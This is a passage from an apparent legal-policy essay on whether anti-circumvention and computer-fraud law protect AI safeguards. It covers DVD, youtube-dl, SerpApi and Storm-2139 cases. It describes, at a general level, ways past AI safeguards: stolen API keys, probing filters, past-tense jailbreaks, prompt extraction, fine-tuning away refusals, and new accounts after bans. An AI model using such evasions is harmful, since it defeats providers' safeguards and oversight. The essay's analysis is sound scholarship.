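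Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, scored about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave the same figure in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October. Moonshot hadn't published the weights of K3.1 Pro by then, so the gap may have narrowed since.

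All of these figures are averages over many tasks, so an open model with the same overall score as Fable 5.1 may be better or worse at a particular dangerous task. The lag could also grow if closed providers get better at preventing distillation. As Raschka points out, companies may reach these scores earlier with models they haven't released, which would give them extra time to warn people.

As with Denuvo, a delay of two or three months may be enough to protect a provider's sales, but it protects much less against a lasting danger unless someone uses the time to prepare.

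### Can defenders use the time?

Temporary limits on access to a model can do lasting good in cybersecurity, because a software flaw stops being useful to attackers once people have installed a fix. When Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said at the time that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of the model.

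Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has long supported open models, thinks such warnings went too far. He considers GLM-5.3 roughly as capable at hacking as Mythos was in April. More than a month after Z.AI published its weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Mythos had leaked in April, the result would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

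Developers then disclosed an unusual number of critical flaws in widely used software, and reports of break-ins increased, during what some people called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He thought "fine" might be the wrong word for a period that would require a lot of expensive repair work. But he took the strain on security teams as a sign that defenders were responding.

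Lambert's argument has a gap because defenders had months to prepare before GLM-5.3 arrived. If little went wrong in September, the delay may be part of the reason. A leak in April would have given attackers the same ability while many of those flaws were still open. But it is hard to know how much of the repair work during those months happened because of Mythos.

Fixing a flaw can also briefly help attackers, because browser makers such as Mozilla often publish the corrected code before users receive the update, and an attacker can study it to find the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn such corrections into working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. Lambert noted that an attacker would still have to get a victim to visit a malicious website. But when a defender takes weeks to distribute a fix, more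 attackers can now exploit the flaw in the meantime.

A browser can update itself within days. Hospitals may run old equipment for years because an update could interrupt treatment, and many home routers never get updates at all. Biological defences can take longer still, since a new vaccine must be developed, tested and manufactured. Six months' warning could be enough to protect most Firefox users but far too little to protect people from a new virus.

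## What has anti-circumvention law achieved?

Anti-circumvention law has put many companies out of business for selling tools that break digital locks, but most of those tools, or free replacements for them, are still easy to get. The main American law is Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998 with films, music and software in mind. Copyright owners and web companies are now using it against firms that collect data from public websites, and judges disagree about how broadly it applies.

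### How Section 1201 works

Copyright law already forbade most unauthorised copying before 1998. Section 1201 also lets a copyright owner sue people who break a lock, or help others break it, usually without proving that anyone made an illegal copy.

Anti-circumvention law distinguishes two kinds of lock. An access control governs who can get at a work. DVD encryption, for example, lets only licensed players show the film. A copy control lets people watch or listen to a work but stops them from copying it.

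| | Getting round it yourself | Supplying a tool or service for getting round it |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Illegal under 1201(a)(1) | Illegal under 1201(a)(2) |
| Copy control | Not illegal under Section 1201 | Illegal under 1201(b) |

Section 1201 does not ban the act of bypassing a copy control. Congress left this gap because copying can be legal, for example to quote a film in a review, and ordinary copyright law already covers illegal copies. Someone accused of personally bypassing a lock can therefore avoid liability under Section 1201 by showing that the lock controlled only copying.

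Even a weak access control can meet the legal definition. According to the version quoted by Barry Sookman (2025), a Canadian copyright lawyer, the control has to require some information, process or treatment, applied "with the authority of the copyright owner", before anyone can reach the work. Google has since had a lot of trouble with the authority requirement. Circumvention is also defined broadly and includes avoiding or bypassing a lock as well as decrypting it.

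TorrentFreak's *Yout.com Hopes Supreme Court's Cox Ruling Helps Its Case; RIAA Disagrees* sets out three tests, any one of which makes a tool illegal: its maker designed it mainly for circumvention, it has little other commercial use, or somebody markets it for circumvention. A program with plenty of innocent uses can therefore still be illegal if its maker advertises it as a way to break digital locks.

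Courts can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention or each tool supplied, even if the plaintiff can't prove a loss. Anyone who breaks the law wilfully for profit can also go to prison for up to five years for a first offence.

Every three years, on the advice of the US Copyright Office, the Librarian of Congress grants temporary exemptions from the ban on bypassing access controls. These have allowed people to repair cars and tractors, unlock phones and take clips from films for teaching, though in 2024 the Librarian rejected a proposed exemption for research on AI systems. The exemptions cover only the act of bypassing, so a farmer may legally bypass the lock on his tractor's software, but a company that sells him a tool for the job may still be breaking the law.

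### The DVD case

In January 2000, in *Universal v. Reimerdes*, eight film studios sued three men for posting DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs, on their websites. Shawn Reimerdes and another defendant settled, leaving Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*. When Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered Corley to take DeCSS down, he did so and linked to other sites that had it.

Corley's lawyers argued that people needed DeCSS to watch their own DVDs on computers running Linux, which had no licensed player at the time. Kaplan replied that the programmers' motives didn't matter once Corley was supplying the program to everybody. He also rejected the argument that the DVD lock was too weak to qualify for legal protection. In August 2000 he banned Corley from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it, and an appeals court upheld the ruling the next year.

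The studios had won completely, but DeCSS was as easy to find as before. Norwegian courts acquitted Jon Johansen, who had helped create DeCSS as a teenager. VideoLAN, the French non-profit behind the video player VLC, has for more than twenty years offered a free software library that unlocks DVDs by another method.

The ruling had much more effect on companies. In 2004 American courts stopped 321 Studios, a Missouri firm, from selling its popular DVD-copying software, and it closed within months. In 2008 RealNetworks released RealDVD, which saved a film to a computer but kept the copy locked. It lost in court too, and paid the studios and the DVD licensing body $4.5 million to settle. Anyone willing to look for a free program could still copy a DVD, but Americans couldn't buy an easy-to-use program in a shop. That probably discouraged many people who would never have searched for a free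 one.

### youtube-dl leaves GitHub and comes back

On 23 October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) asked GitHub to remove the video downloader youtube-dl and 17 copies of it. The RIAA said that youtube-dl circumvented what it called YouTube's "rolling cipher", the changing code that a player has to run to find a video's real address. It also pointed out that the developers had tested the program on songs by Taylor Swift and other stars.

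GitHub took all 18 projects down. The DMCA has a procedure for removing infringing copies that lets the accused person object and get the material back. But the RIAA was complaining about a circumvention tool, and the law provides no such procedure for those.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, then wrote to GitHub on the developers' behalf. It argued that youtube-dl ran the same code that YouTube sends to every browser, so there was no lock to break. The developers removed the songs from their tests, and GitHub restored the project on 16 November. GitHub also promised to have lawyers and engineers examine future complaints of this kind, and set aside $1 million to help developers defend themselves.

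youtube-dl had been off GitHub for 24 days, but people could still get it from the developers' own website and from the many copies that users posted in protest. yt-dlp, the version that most people use now, appeared within months. Since the RIAA never sued the developers, no American court decided whether youtube-dl was legal.

Record companies had more success in Germany, where they sued the small German company that hosted youtube-dl's website but had no part in writing the program. A Hamburg court ruled against the company, and the site went offline in 2023, though the program stayed on GitHub. Complete Music Update (2024) reported that the appeal court had upheld the decision, which the record industry's international federation called "a powerful message" to companies that serve infringers.

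### Suing the ripping websites

Most people who want a song from YouTube use a stream-ripping website rather than install a program like youtube-dl. They paste in the video's address, and the site gives them an audio file and shows them ads. Complete Music Update notes that many of these sites run on youtube-dl's code. The record industry can't get rid of the code, but it can target popular websites much more easily.

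How easy it is to shut down a stream-ripping site depends largely on where its owner lives. YouTube-mp3, once the most popular of these sites, belonged to a German who shut it down in 2017 to settle a lawsuit by the record companies. Tofig Kurbanov, a Russian, ran two others, FLVTO.biz and 2conv.com. An American court ruled against him by default in 2021 because he had stopped taking part in the case, and later awarded the record companies $83 million. TorrentFreak (2023) reported that the RIAA expected this to deter similar sites, while Kurbanov appealed. An American judgment of that size is very hard to collect from somebody in Russia.

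In 2020 Johnathan Nader, the American who runs the stream-ripping site Yout, sued the RIAA and asked a Connecticut court to declare the site legal. The RIAA had persuaded Google to remove many links to Yout from its search results, which cut the site's advertising income. The judge dismissed the case in 2022, saying that Yout had failed to show that it didn't circumvent YouTube's protection. According to Complete Music Update (2022), the RIAA's chief lawyer said the ruling confirmed that stream-ripping was "a plain violation" of the law.

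Nader appealed to the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, with support from GitHub and the EFF. In spring 2026 his lawyers pointed the court to a new Supreme Court decision in favour of the internet provider Cox, which held that a company isn't liable for its customers' piracy merely because it knows that some of them use its service to pirate. The RIAA answered that the Cox case was about helping people to infringe copyright, while Section 1201 can ban a tool even if it has legal uses. The RIAA seems to be right about Section 1201, because the law's three tests for tools fairly plainly allow such a ban.

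The Second Circuit doesn't appear to have ruled yet. Nader was still running Yout in spring 2026, more than five years after he went to court, so a supplier with a known name and an American address can keep operating for years while a case is undecided.

### Can a video that anyone may watch be locked?

The Second Circuit is considering whether the rolling cipher is an access control. According to *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers* (Van der Sar, 2025), Yout says that access isn't restricted because anybody with a browser can watch the videos. The RIAA says that being allowed to watch a stream doesn't give you the right to download the file.

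I find Yout's side more natural, since a browser has to receive the video to show it, and YouTube wants to prevent users from keeping a copy. That sounds like a copy control. But the DVD cases weigh against Yout. A DVD's buyer may watch it as often as he likes, and courts have still treated its encryption as an access control because it limits playback to licensed players.

That precedent helped the record companies in *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs*. Uncharted Labs makes Udio, an AI music generator, and the record companies say it used a stream-ripping tool to collect their songs from YouTube as training data. The claim would fail if YouTube's rolling cipher were a copy control, because the companies accused Uncharted of getting round a lock, not of supplying tools. In 2026 the court refused to dismiss the claim. Loeb & Loeb's *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs, Inc* explains that the judge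 relied on the DVD cases but let Uncharted argue again that the cipher is a copy control when there was more evidence about how it works.

*Cordova v. Huneault*, also decided in 2026, was a dispute between two YouTubers. Cordova accused Huneault of using a ripping tool to take clips from his videos for Huneault's own. Copyright law sometimes allows people to borrow clips for commentary, but this claim concerned how Huneault had obtained them. A California judge let the claim proceed, accepting for the time being that a video anyone can watch can still have a lock on the downloadable file.

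YouTubers have since brought similar claims against companies that train AI models to make video. Judges refused to dismiss cases against Snap in August (MediaPost, *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle*, 2026) and against Apple in October (MediaPost, *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping*, 2026). Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reports that the creators plausibly alleged that TikTok's owner circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections. Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says* reports that a New York judge also let a case against the video company Runway continue.

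None of these companies has lost yet. When a defendant asks for an early dismissal, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation. Evidence about how YouTube's system works could still change the result. But the rulings already put pressure on the companies, because litigating past this stage is expensive and a company that copied millions of videos could owe up to $2,500 for each one.

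### Google and Reddit sue over the same barrier

SerpApi, a Texas company with about 42 employees, sends automated searches to Google and sells the results. Its customers include Nvidia, Uber and the AI search company Perplexity. In January 2025 Google introduced SearchGuard, which makes unfamiliar browsers run a small test and turns away those that fail. Google alleges that SearchGuard blocked SerpApi at first but that SerpApi soon got past it, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Google says SerpApi disguised its requests as those of human users and, when one browser passed the test, shared the resulting pass with others that hadn't taken it.

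Google sued SerpApi under Section 1201 in December 2025. In *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping* (DeLaine Prado, 2025), Google's general counsel said SerpApi was overriding websites' and rights holders' choices about who should have access to their content.

SerpApi calculated that even the minimum of $200 per search would come to $7.06 trillion, which implies about 35 billion searches. Its lawyers argued that Congress can't have meant the law to produce a figure larger than most countries' economies, PPC Land reported. The total depends on what counts as one act. It would be far smaller if a court counted each test that SerpApi solved rather than each search that used the shared pass.

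On 20 July 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the whole case. Section 1201 protects locks on copyrighted works, and a page of links and facts might not contain any copyrighted work. She dismissed Google's claim over such pages permanently. Other search results include copyrighted material, such as a licensed photograph in the information box beside the links. Google hadn't shown that the owners of these photographs had authorised SearchGuard, but she gave it another chance to do so.

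In August, Google tried to show it had permission, naming four sources: a licence from Reddit, agreements with two unnamed companies and its own privacy policy. SerpApi (2026) replied to the court that Google hadn't produced or quoted the agreements. It added that Google's only example pictures showed the baseball players Babe Ruth and Willie Mays, and that the 1921 photograph of Ruth was out of copyright.

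The judge rejected all four on 9 November, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). She gave Google until 30 November to file a third version, or the case would end for good. In *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, Schwartz (2026) stressed that the judge hadn't ruled that SerpApi's scraping was lawful. No third version seems to have been reported since.

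Reddit sued SerpApi and Perplexity in New York over the same barrier, alleging that they bypassed it to collect Reddit posts from Google's results. The court let most of the case go ahead. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*, the judge answered the argument that SearchGuard can't control access to pages any human can read by comparing SearchGuard to a front door that recognises faces and opens for residents but not for other visitors.

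The two judges reached different results, but both accepted that disguising a bot as a person can be circumvention, and both allowed a company to sue without owning the copyright in question. They differed over the copyright owners' permission. In New York, it was enough that Reddit's agreements with its users and with Google broadly authorised measures to control access. In California, Google relied partly on the same agreement with Reddit and failed.

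Some of that difference comes from what each company told the court. Reddit described specific restrictions in its agreement with Google, and it also owns tens of thousands of posts and comments that its staff wrote. If SerpApi's account is fair, Google offered only a second-hand description of the agreement. Google might do better if it showed the judge the contract, but its claim over ordinary links would still fail. The New York ruling doesn't contradict that, because Reddit sued only over Reddit's content.

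Google's position is also awkward because it built its search engine by copying other people's websites. Meredith Rose, a DMCA specialist quoted by Novaknown, said the company had talked itself "into a little bit of a corner". To win, it has to tell the court that its results pages are full of other people's copyrighted work.

The New York ruling also matters to customers of scraping services. The judge found that even though SerpApi supplied the tool, Perplexity could itself be liable for circumvention because it ran the searches and chose what to look for. But the judge dismissed Reddit's claim under Section 1201(b), because SearchGuard doesn't control what people do with a page after they get it.

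The law protects a barrier only if it does something to keep people out, though. In *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, a publisher complained that OpenAI had ignored robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a website's owner wants bots to leave alone. Barry Sookman reports that in 2025 the court compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign. A bot can read robots.txt and still open the pages it lists, so the file isn't an access control.

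| Barrier | What it does | What courts have decided so far |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Asks bots to stay away | Not an access control |
| SearchGuard | Tests whether a visitor is human | Plausibly an access control for Reddit's content; Google hasn't shown that the owners authorised it |
| YouTube's rolling cipher | Hides the real address of the video file | Plausibly an access control |
| DVD encryption | Scrambles the film itself | An access control |

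SerpApi is still in business. After the July ruling, SerpApi (2026) announced that it would keep supporting "developers, AI companies, researchers, and businesses". So far Google has had more success with engineering than with the law. When another company, DataForSEO, found a cheaper way to collect long lists of results, Google blocked it within five days, according to PPC Land. Schwartz also thinks Google is doing a good job of stopping many scrapers by other means.

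### $322 million and nobody to pay it

In December 2025 the pirate library Anna's Archive announced that it had copied about 86 million music files from Spotify. Spotify and the big record companies sued. The site's anonymous operators never answered the suit, so in April 2026 a New York court entered a default judgment against them for $322 million.

Most of that came from Section 1201. The court awarded $300 million for circumventing the locks on 120,000 files, at the maximum of $2,500 each:

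120,000 × $2,500 = $300 million

At the minimum of $200 per file, damages for the same files would have been $24 million. Nobody appeared in court to argue for the lower figure, and the amount hardly matters because the record companies don't know who to collect it from.

The orders against other companies had more effect. A website needs a domain name, and the organisations that manage domain names are easy to find. Anna's Archive lost its .org address in January 2026 and several others later, but it moved to new ones. Volunteers also share much of its collection directly between their own computers, so closing the website wouldn't remove the files.

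A pirate site loses some visitors when it moves, because they can't find the new address or they land on an imitation that tries to infect their computers. But someone who wants a particular book or song will usually find it.

### Names, money and addresses

The outcome of these cases has depended more on whether the plaintiff could find the supplier and take something from them than on who was legally right. 321 Studios sold its product in shops and closed within months of losing. The owner of YouTube-mp3 lived in Germany and gave up his site. In 2024, Nintendo sued the American company behind Yuzu, a program for playing Switch games on other devices. The company agreed within about a week to pay $2.4 million and stop distributing Yuzu, but other programmers were posting their own versions within days.

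SerpApi and Yout are exceptions because they are still operating despite being identifiable and having American addresses. SerpApi has survived because Google hasn't shown that the owners of the copyrighted material authorised its barrier, and Yout because its appeal is taking so long. The threat of a lawsuit can also deter people the plaintiff can't identify. The bypass group DenuvOwO, for example, disbanded after Denuvo sued somebody else.

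I would expect a similar law for AI companies to shut down identifiable suppliers with assets and a reachable address, and mostly to make the rest relocate. An American start-up that openly sold unauthorised access to Claude would probably close soon after the first legal letter, and its investors would insist on it. But most of the shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues studied had anonymous operators, who could reopen at a new address within days.

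## Does anti-circumvention law protect AI safeguards?

Anti-circumvention law probably doesn't protect most AI safeguards. Section 1201 fits passwords and API keys fairly well, but it fits refusals and content filters badly, and it gives the creator of an open-weight model almost no protection. Providers have a much better claim against people who steal keys under computer-fraud law. They mostly have to rely on closing accounts to deal with people who talk a model into something it should refuse.

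The US Copyright Office worked through many of these questions in 2024, after researchers asked for permission to get past AI safeguards.

### What the researchers asked for

Jonathan Weiss first requested an exemption from Section 1201 so that people could study bias in generative AI models. The bug-bounty company HackerOne, a coalition called the Hacking Policy Council, and researchers from MIT, Princeton and Stanford supported him and broadened the request to cover research into discrimination, copyright infringement and other harmful outputs. They called this "AI trustworthiness research".

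Security researchers already had an exemption for testing software in good faith. The supporters feared that it wouldn't cover someone who got a chatbot to produce racist answers, because a racist answer may not count as a security flaw.

The bodies that license DVD and Blu-ray encryption opposed the request, along with trade groups for film studios, record companies and app developers. Some of their objections were about the wording of the supporters' draft, which was so broad that it might have let people break the locks on a disc player that happened to contain some AI. They also argued that the AI companies' terms of service, not Section 1201, were hindering the researchers.

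### Why the Copyright Office refused

Shira Perlmutter, then the Register of Copyrights, largely agreed with that last argument. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she called the research valuable and thought it was probably fair use, which copyright law allows without the owner's permission. She recommended refusing the exemption because Section 1201 didn't seem to forbid the research.

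The supporters had described researchers who opened a new account after a ban or borrowed a colleague's. Perlmutter accepted that a login system is a classic access control. But a valid password makes the system open as its owner designed it to, and most of the district courts that have considered the question have held that entering one isn't circumvention, even if the person has no right to use it.

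Researchers also run into rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can send in a given time. An access control has to require some information, process or treatment before it lets anyone in, but a rate limit only requires people to wait. One supposed circumvention method was a program that paused longer after each error message, which is a way of obeying the limit. OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do this.

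Filters and trained refusals failed the same test. A filter doesn't require a password or anything like one, and an almost endless variety of requests will get through it. A jailbreak also leaves the filter running. The system processes the cleverly worded request like any other but wrongly allows it.

Perlmutter was also doubtful about fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a model further on their own examples. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals, and researchers had found that this sometimes happens by accident, even with harmless examples. That makes it hard to describe the original training as an effective lock.

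The evidence suggested that the harm came from the companies' control over accounts. One research team left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of its main jailbreak experiment because its operator, Baidu, suspended accounts after repeated attempts. Reid Southen was investigating whether the image generator Midjourney copied films. After Midjourney banned his account, he had to open two more to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those and kept his subscription fees. Nobody had threatened him with legal action under Section 1201, and an exemption wouldn't have required Midjourney to restore his accounts.

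Perlmutter thought an exemption might backfire by implying that everyone it didn't cover was breaking the law. The Librarian of Congress followed her recommendation. The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027, and Perlmutter invited the researchers to try again if they could show that Section 1201 itself was hindering their research.

Her analysis is careful, but it doesn't bind a court. She also found little evidence about which copyrighted works the safeguards protect. Two years later, the judges in the SerpApi cases interpreted circumvention somewhat more broadly, accepting that disguising a bot as a person could qualify. SearchGuard, the barrier in those cases, works much like the check an AI company uses to recognise its official client, but not like a content filter. Section 1201 may therefore be more useful against unofficial clients than against people seeking help with weapons.

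### The Commerce Department's disagreement

The Register must consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, before making her recommendations. NTIA's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024), a letter sent about three weeks before her decision, supported the researchers.

NTIA agreed with her about accounts and rate limits. It pointed out that if opening a second account after a ban were circumvention, a huge number of ordinary disputes between websites and their users would become federal cases, and some might become crimes.

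The two agencies disagreed about some jailbreaks. NTIA gave the example of a model's system prompt, which may be copyrighted if it is long. Companies often train their models not to reveal it. NTIA thought that someone who got the model to print the prompt would be circumventing an access control to reach a copyrighted work.

NTIA's example is the best case for applying Section 1201 to wording alone, because the safeguard at least protects a copyrighted work. But applying the law this way would help a provider enforce very few of the rules in its usage policy. If someone talks a model into writing ransomware, the model generates new text, and the provider doesn't own a copyright in it. The example also fits the legal definition awkwardly, because a model trained to keep its instructions secret is supposed to refuse everybody, whereas a password lets in the people who have it.

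They also disagreed about what counts as evidence that a law discourages research. NTIA gave weight to an open letter, signed by more than 350 academics, about the effect of account bans and legal threats. Perlmutter wanted at least one concrete example of a project dropped because of Section 1201. Her demand is understandable, but abandoned projects are hard to document, and a university's lawyers may stop one very early. NTIA added that breaking a user agreement usually carries a much smaller penalty than violating Section 1201, so the statute could deter people whom the agreement alone would not.

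NTIA had asked that, if the Register refused the exemption, she state plainly which techniques fell outside the law, and she did so at length. The researchers didn't get the exemption, but they got an official opinion that most of what they do isn't circumvention.

### Does an AI company own what its model produces?

Section 1201 protects only barriers around copyrighted works. Henderson and Lemley argue that AI companies probably have no copyright in what users receive, which is a model's outputs and, if the model is open-weight, its weights.

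American copyright requires a human author. In 2023 the Copyright Office compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, who decides how to carry them out. When a machine takes the artist's place, there may be no author. The company that built the machine had even less to do with the particular poem or picture than the user who asked for it, and most companies' terms give any rights to the user anyway.

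The argument about weights is similar. Engineers choose the training data and method, but an automated process sets the billions of weights. Even if the engineers' choices were creative enough to count as authorship, copyright doesn't cover a procedure or method of operation, and weights are arguably one or the other.

Software licences usually rely on copyright. If a licence allows only non-commercial use and a company sells the program, the company is infringing even if it never agreed to the licence. Without copyright, the creator has only a contract, which binds only the people who accepted it. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of Claude's answers from proxy operators, but that purchase would not have made SenseTime a party to Anthropic's terms.

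A contract may also be unenforceable against someone who accepted it. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name, a doctrine called pre-emption, and courts disagree about how far it goes. In 1996 a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that forbade commercial use of a telephone directory on disc, although nobody owned a copyright in the listings. The federal appeals court in New York has since refused to let the lyrics site Genius use its terms to stop Google from copying lyrics that Genius didn't own. In California, Judge William Alsup rejected a claim by the social network X against Bright Data, which had collected X users' public posts, because he thought X was trying to create a private copyright system.

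The bans on distillation look legally weakest, since they forbid people from copying and learning from text that the provider doesn't own. Henderson and Lemley also think AI companies have a reason not to sue over them. Many of these companies trained their models on websites whose terms forbade it, so winning could set a precedent that those websites could use against the companies.

There are good replies to this, and Henderson and Lemley make some of them. They accept that rules against harmful use have a better chance than rules against competition. In their example, a group uses ChatGPT to run a disinformation campaign and OpenAI sues for breach of contract. OpenAI could say it objects to the deception and the damage to its reputation, not to the copying of text, and a court might well agree that copyright law doesn't cover those harms.

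A hosted model also depends on ordinary software, including the interface, the filters and the programs that route requests. Human programmers wrote much of it, so a provider can claim copyright in that part even if it has none in the model.

The most important reply to this argument is that a provider doesn't need to own its model's answers to stop selling them. Anthropic can close an account without first getting a court to rule on whether its terms survive pre-emption. Henderson and Lemley's argument is therefore strongest where the model's creator has no account to close, as with open-weight models and resold transcripts.

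They would prefer legislatures to ban harmful uses of AI directly. A law against making sexual images of real people without consent applies to everyone who makes them, including those who never accepted a company's terms.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft has tried to use Section 1201 in a way that Perlmutter doubted would work. In December 2024 it sued a group it calls Storm-2139 for using stolen keys to get into its Azure cloud service. The *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025), filed the following February, gives the fullest account of Microsoft's allegations.

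According to Microsoft, the group took API keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft doesn't know exactly how, though programmers often leave keys in public code by mistake. The group then built a client with a simple screen for requesting pictures from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and a relay that sent each request to Microsoft's servers with stolen credentials. People who couldn't have written these programs could use them to make pictures at someone else's expense.

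Users made thousands of harmful images this way, including sexual pictures of celebrities who hadn't consented. The client tried to stop Microsoft's system from rewriting users' requests, and showed them when a filter rejected one. Microsoft says this helped the group learn to get around the filters.

Microsoft noticed the misuse in late July 2024 and cut off the group's access by replacing the stolen keys. It says the group would otherwise have continued past September. Microsoft sued some months later to try to stop the group from coming back with new keys.

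The complaint contains seven claims:

| Claim | What Microsoft objects to |
|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Entering its servers without permission |
| Section 1201(a)(1) | Getting past its key system and filters |
| Section 1201(a)(2) | Supplying other people with the tools to do so |
| Lanham Act, which covers trade marks | Making harmful images whose hidden data named Microsoft as their source |
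| Racketeering law | Running a joint enterprise based on fraud and stolen credentials |
| Trespass to chattels | Interfering with its computers |
| Interference with contracts | Using up money in the accounts of paying customers |

Microsoft didn't sue for breach of contract, although its customer agreement and code of conduct forbid nearly everything the group allegedly did. This is probably because the victims, not the thieves, had signed the agreement. The closest claim Microsoft made was that the group interfered with its contracts with the victims.

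Microsoft asked for its actual losses or, under Section 1201, $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, which comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million. It asked for the same amount again for the supply of the tools. Collecting the money could be very hard because the people accused of providing the tools appear to live in Iran, Austria, Hong Kong, Britain and Vietnam.

Microsoft justified suing in Virginia by pointing out that the organisations that manage .org and .net web addresses have their offices there, and that the group had stored images on an Amazon server in the state. An early court order let Microsoft seize one of the group's websites, and Microsoft later reported that some members blamed one another in response. The court made that order without hearing from the defendants, so it is weak evidence that the Section 1201 theory would succeed if they contested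 it.

Microsoft had also identified an alleged member in Illinois. It dropped its claims against that person to avoid complications if prosecutors brought a criminal case, but kept the right to refile the claims.

Microsoft's main complaint is about how people gained access, so it sued three users even though they don't seem to have made any forbidden images. They appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark. Framing a case this way is useful for a provider because it can prove that a key was stolen more easily than it can persuade a court to enforce its content rules.

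### Three ways past a safeguard

Section 1201 and computer-fraud law have different requirements. A Section 1201 claim against someone who personally got past a barrier needs a copyrighted work, a barrier that counts as an access control, and an act of circumvention.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, applies even when no copyrighted work is involved. The provisions relevant here cover entering a computer without authorisation, or using permitted access to reach parts of it that are off limits. To sue, a company usually has to show losses of at least $5,000 in a year, and the costs of paying people to investigate can quickly reach that amount.

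Courts have narrowed this law considerably. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled in favour of an officer who had searched a police database in return for money, because he was entitled to search the database even though he had misused it. The court worried that a broader reading would turn millions of "otherwise law-abiding citizens" into criminals for breaking rules about computer use. NTIA also cites *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), in which researchers wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to test the sites for discrimination. A federal court in Washington decided that breaking a consumer website's terms in this way wasn't a crime.

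| Question | Using a stolen key | Persuading a hosted model by wording alone | Altering downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a copyrighted work behind the barrier? | Perhaps the provider's server software | Usually not; perhaps a system prompt | Doubtful |
| Does the barrier require authorised information or a process? | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Is this circumvention? | Most district courts suggest not | Probably not | Probably not |
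| Is this unauthorised access to a computer? | Yes | Probably not, if the user's account is valid | No |

A provider has a strong computer-fraud claim against a thief who uses a stolen key, because the thief has no permission to be on the server. The Section 1201 claim is harder. Microsoft says the copyrighted work is the Azure software that routes and filters requests. The thief runs that software but never receives a copy, so a court would have to decide whether he has gained "access" to it under the statute.

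In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a New York court held that a company's use of somebody else's password to enter a rival's system wasn't circumvention. A stolen API key looks much the same, which is a problem for Microsoft. It tries to get round this by also alleging that the group's programs manipulated other parts of each request and interfered with the filters. If it can prove that, its argument is stronger than one based on the stolen key alone.

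Someone who uses his own account and finds a clever wording to get past a filter is much safer under anti-circumvention law. The provider has given him permission to send requests, the filter didn't require any authorised information from him, and the answer doesn't belong to the provider. Henderson and Lemley add that people can get past some safeguards by putting a question in the past tense, which is very different from picking a lock. He may well have broken his contract, and he may be committing a different crime if he uses the answer to hurt somebody.

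His position gets worse if the provider bans him and he returns under a new name. The U.S. Copyright Office thought that a new account with valid credentials fell outside Section 1201, but computer-fraud law may still apply. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company kept connecting to Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its internet address. A federal appeals court in California held that this access was unauthorised even though Facebook's users had agreed to let the company in. An AI provider that wants to use this precedent should tell a banned customer explicitly that he may not come back.

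A provider has very few legal grounds to object when a user alters downloaded weights. The provider has already given the user the whole file, and Henderson and Lemley point out that nobody has to break an access control to reach weights that are open to everyone. Retraining the model may remove its refusals, but those refusals never controlled access to the weights. The user also does the work on his own computer, so he isn't accessing anyone else's. A provider who wants to object has to rely on the licence.

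The answer might be different if a company shipped an encrypted model inside a phone app. Breaking the encryption would be circumvention in the ordinary sense, and the company would own the copyright in much of the app's code. But if a court agreed with Henderson and Lemley that nobody owns a copyright in the weights, a defendant could argue that Section 1201 didn't protect the weights. Film studios have never had this problem because copyright clearly covers films.

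### What broad liability would do to researchers

A provider might want the courts to read Section 1201 more broadly and treat every jailbreak as circumvention. That reading would threaten safety researchers more than criminals, because researchers publish their methods under their own names and work for universities with money, while many people who sell jailbreaks or stolen access are anonymous or live abroad.

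The possible damages are also out of proportion to the work. Automated tests often send a model thousands of requests. If a court counted each of 10,000 successful jailbreaks as a separate violation, damages would range from $2 million to $25 million. A researcher who published the testing program might face a further claim for supplying a circumvention tool, which the exemptions granted every three years don't cover.

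Since 2022, the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. But that policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and research into bias may not count as security research. In 2024, the department's computer-crime section asked the Copyright Office to consider how to more clearly protect research into harmful outputs.

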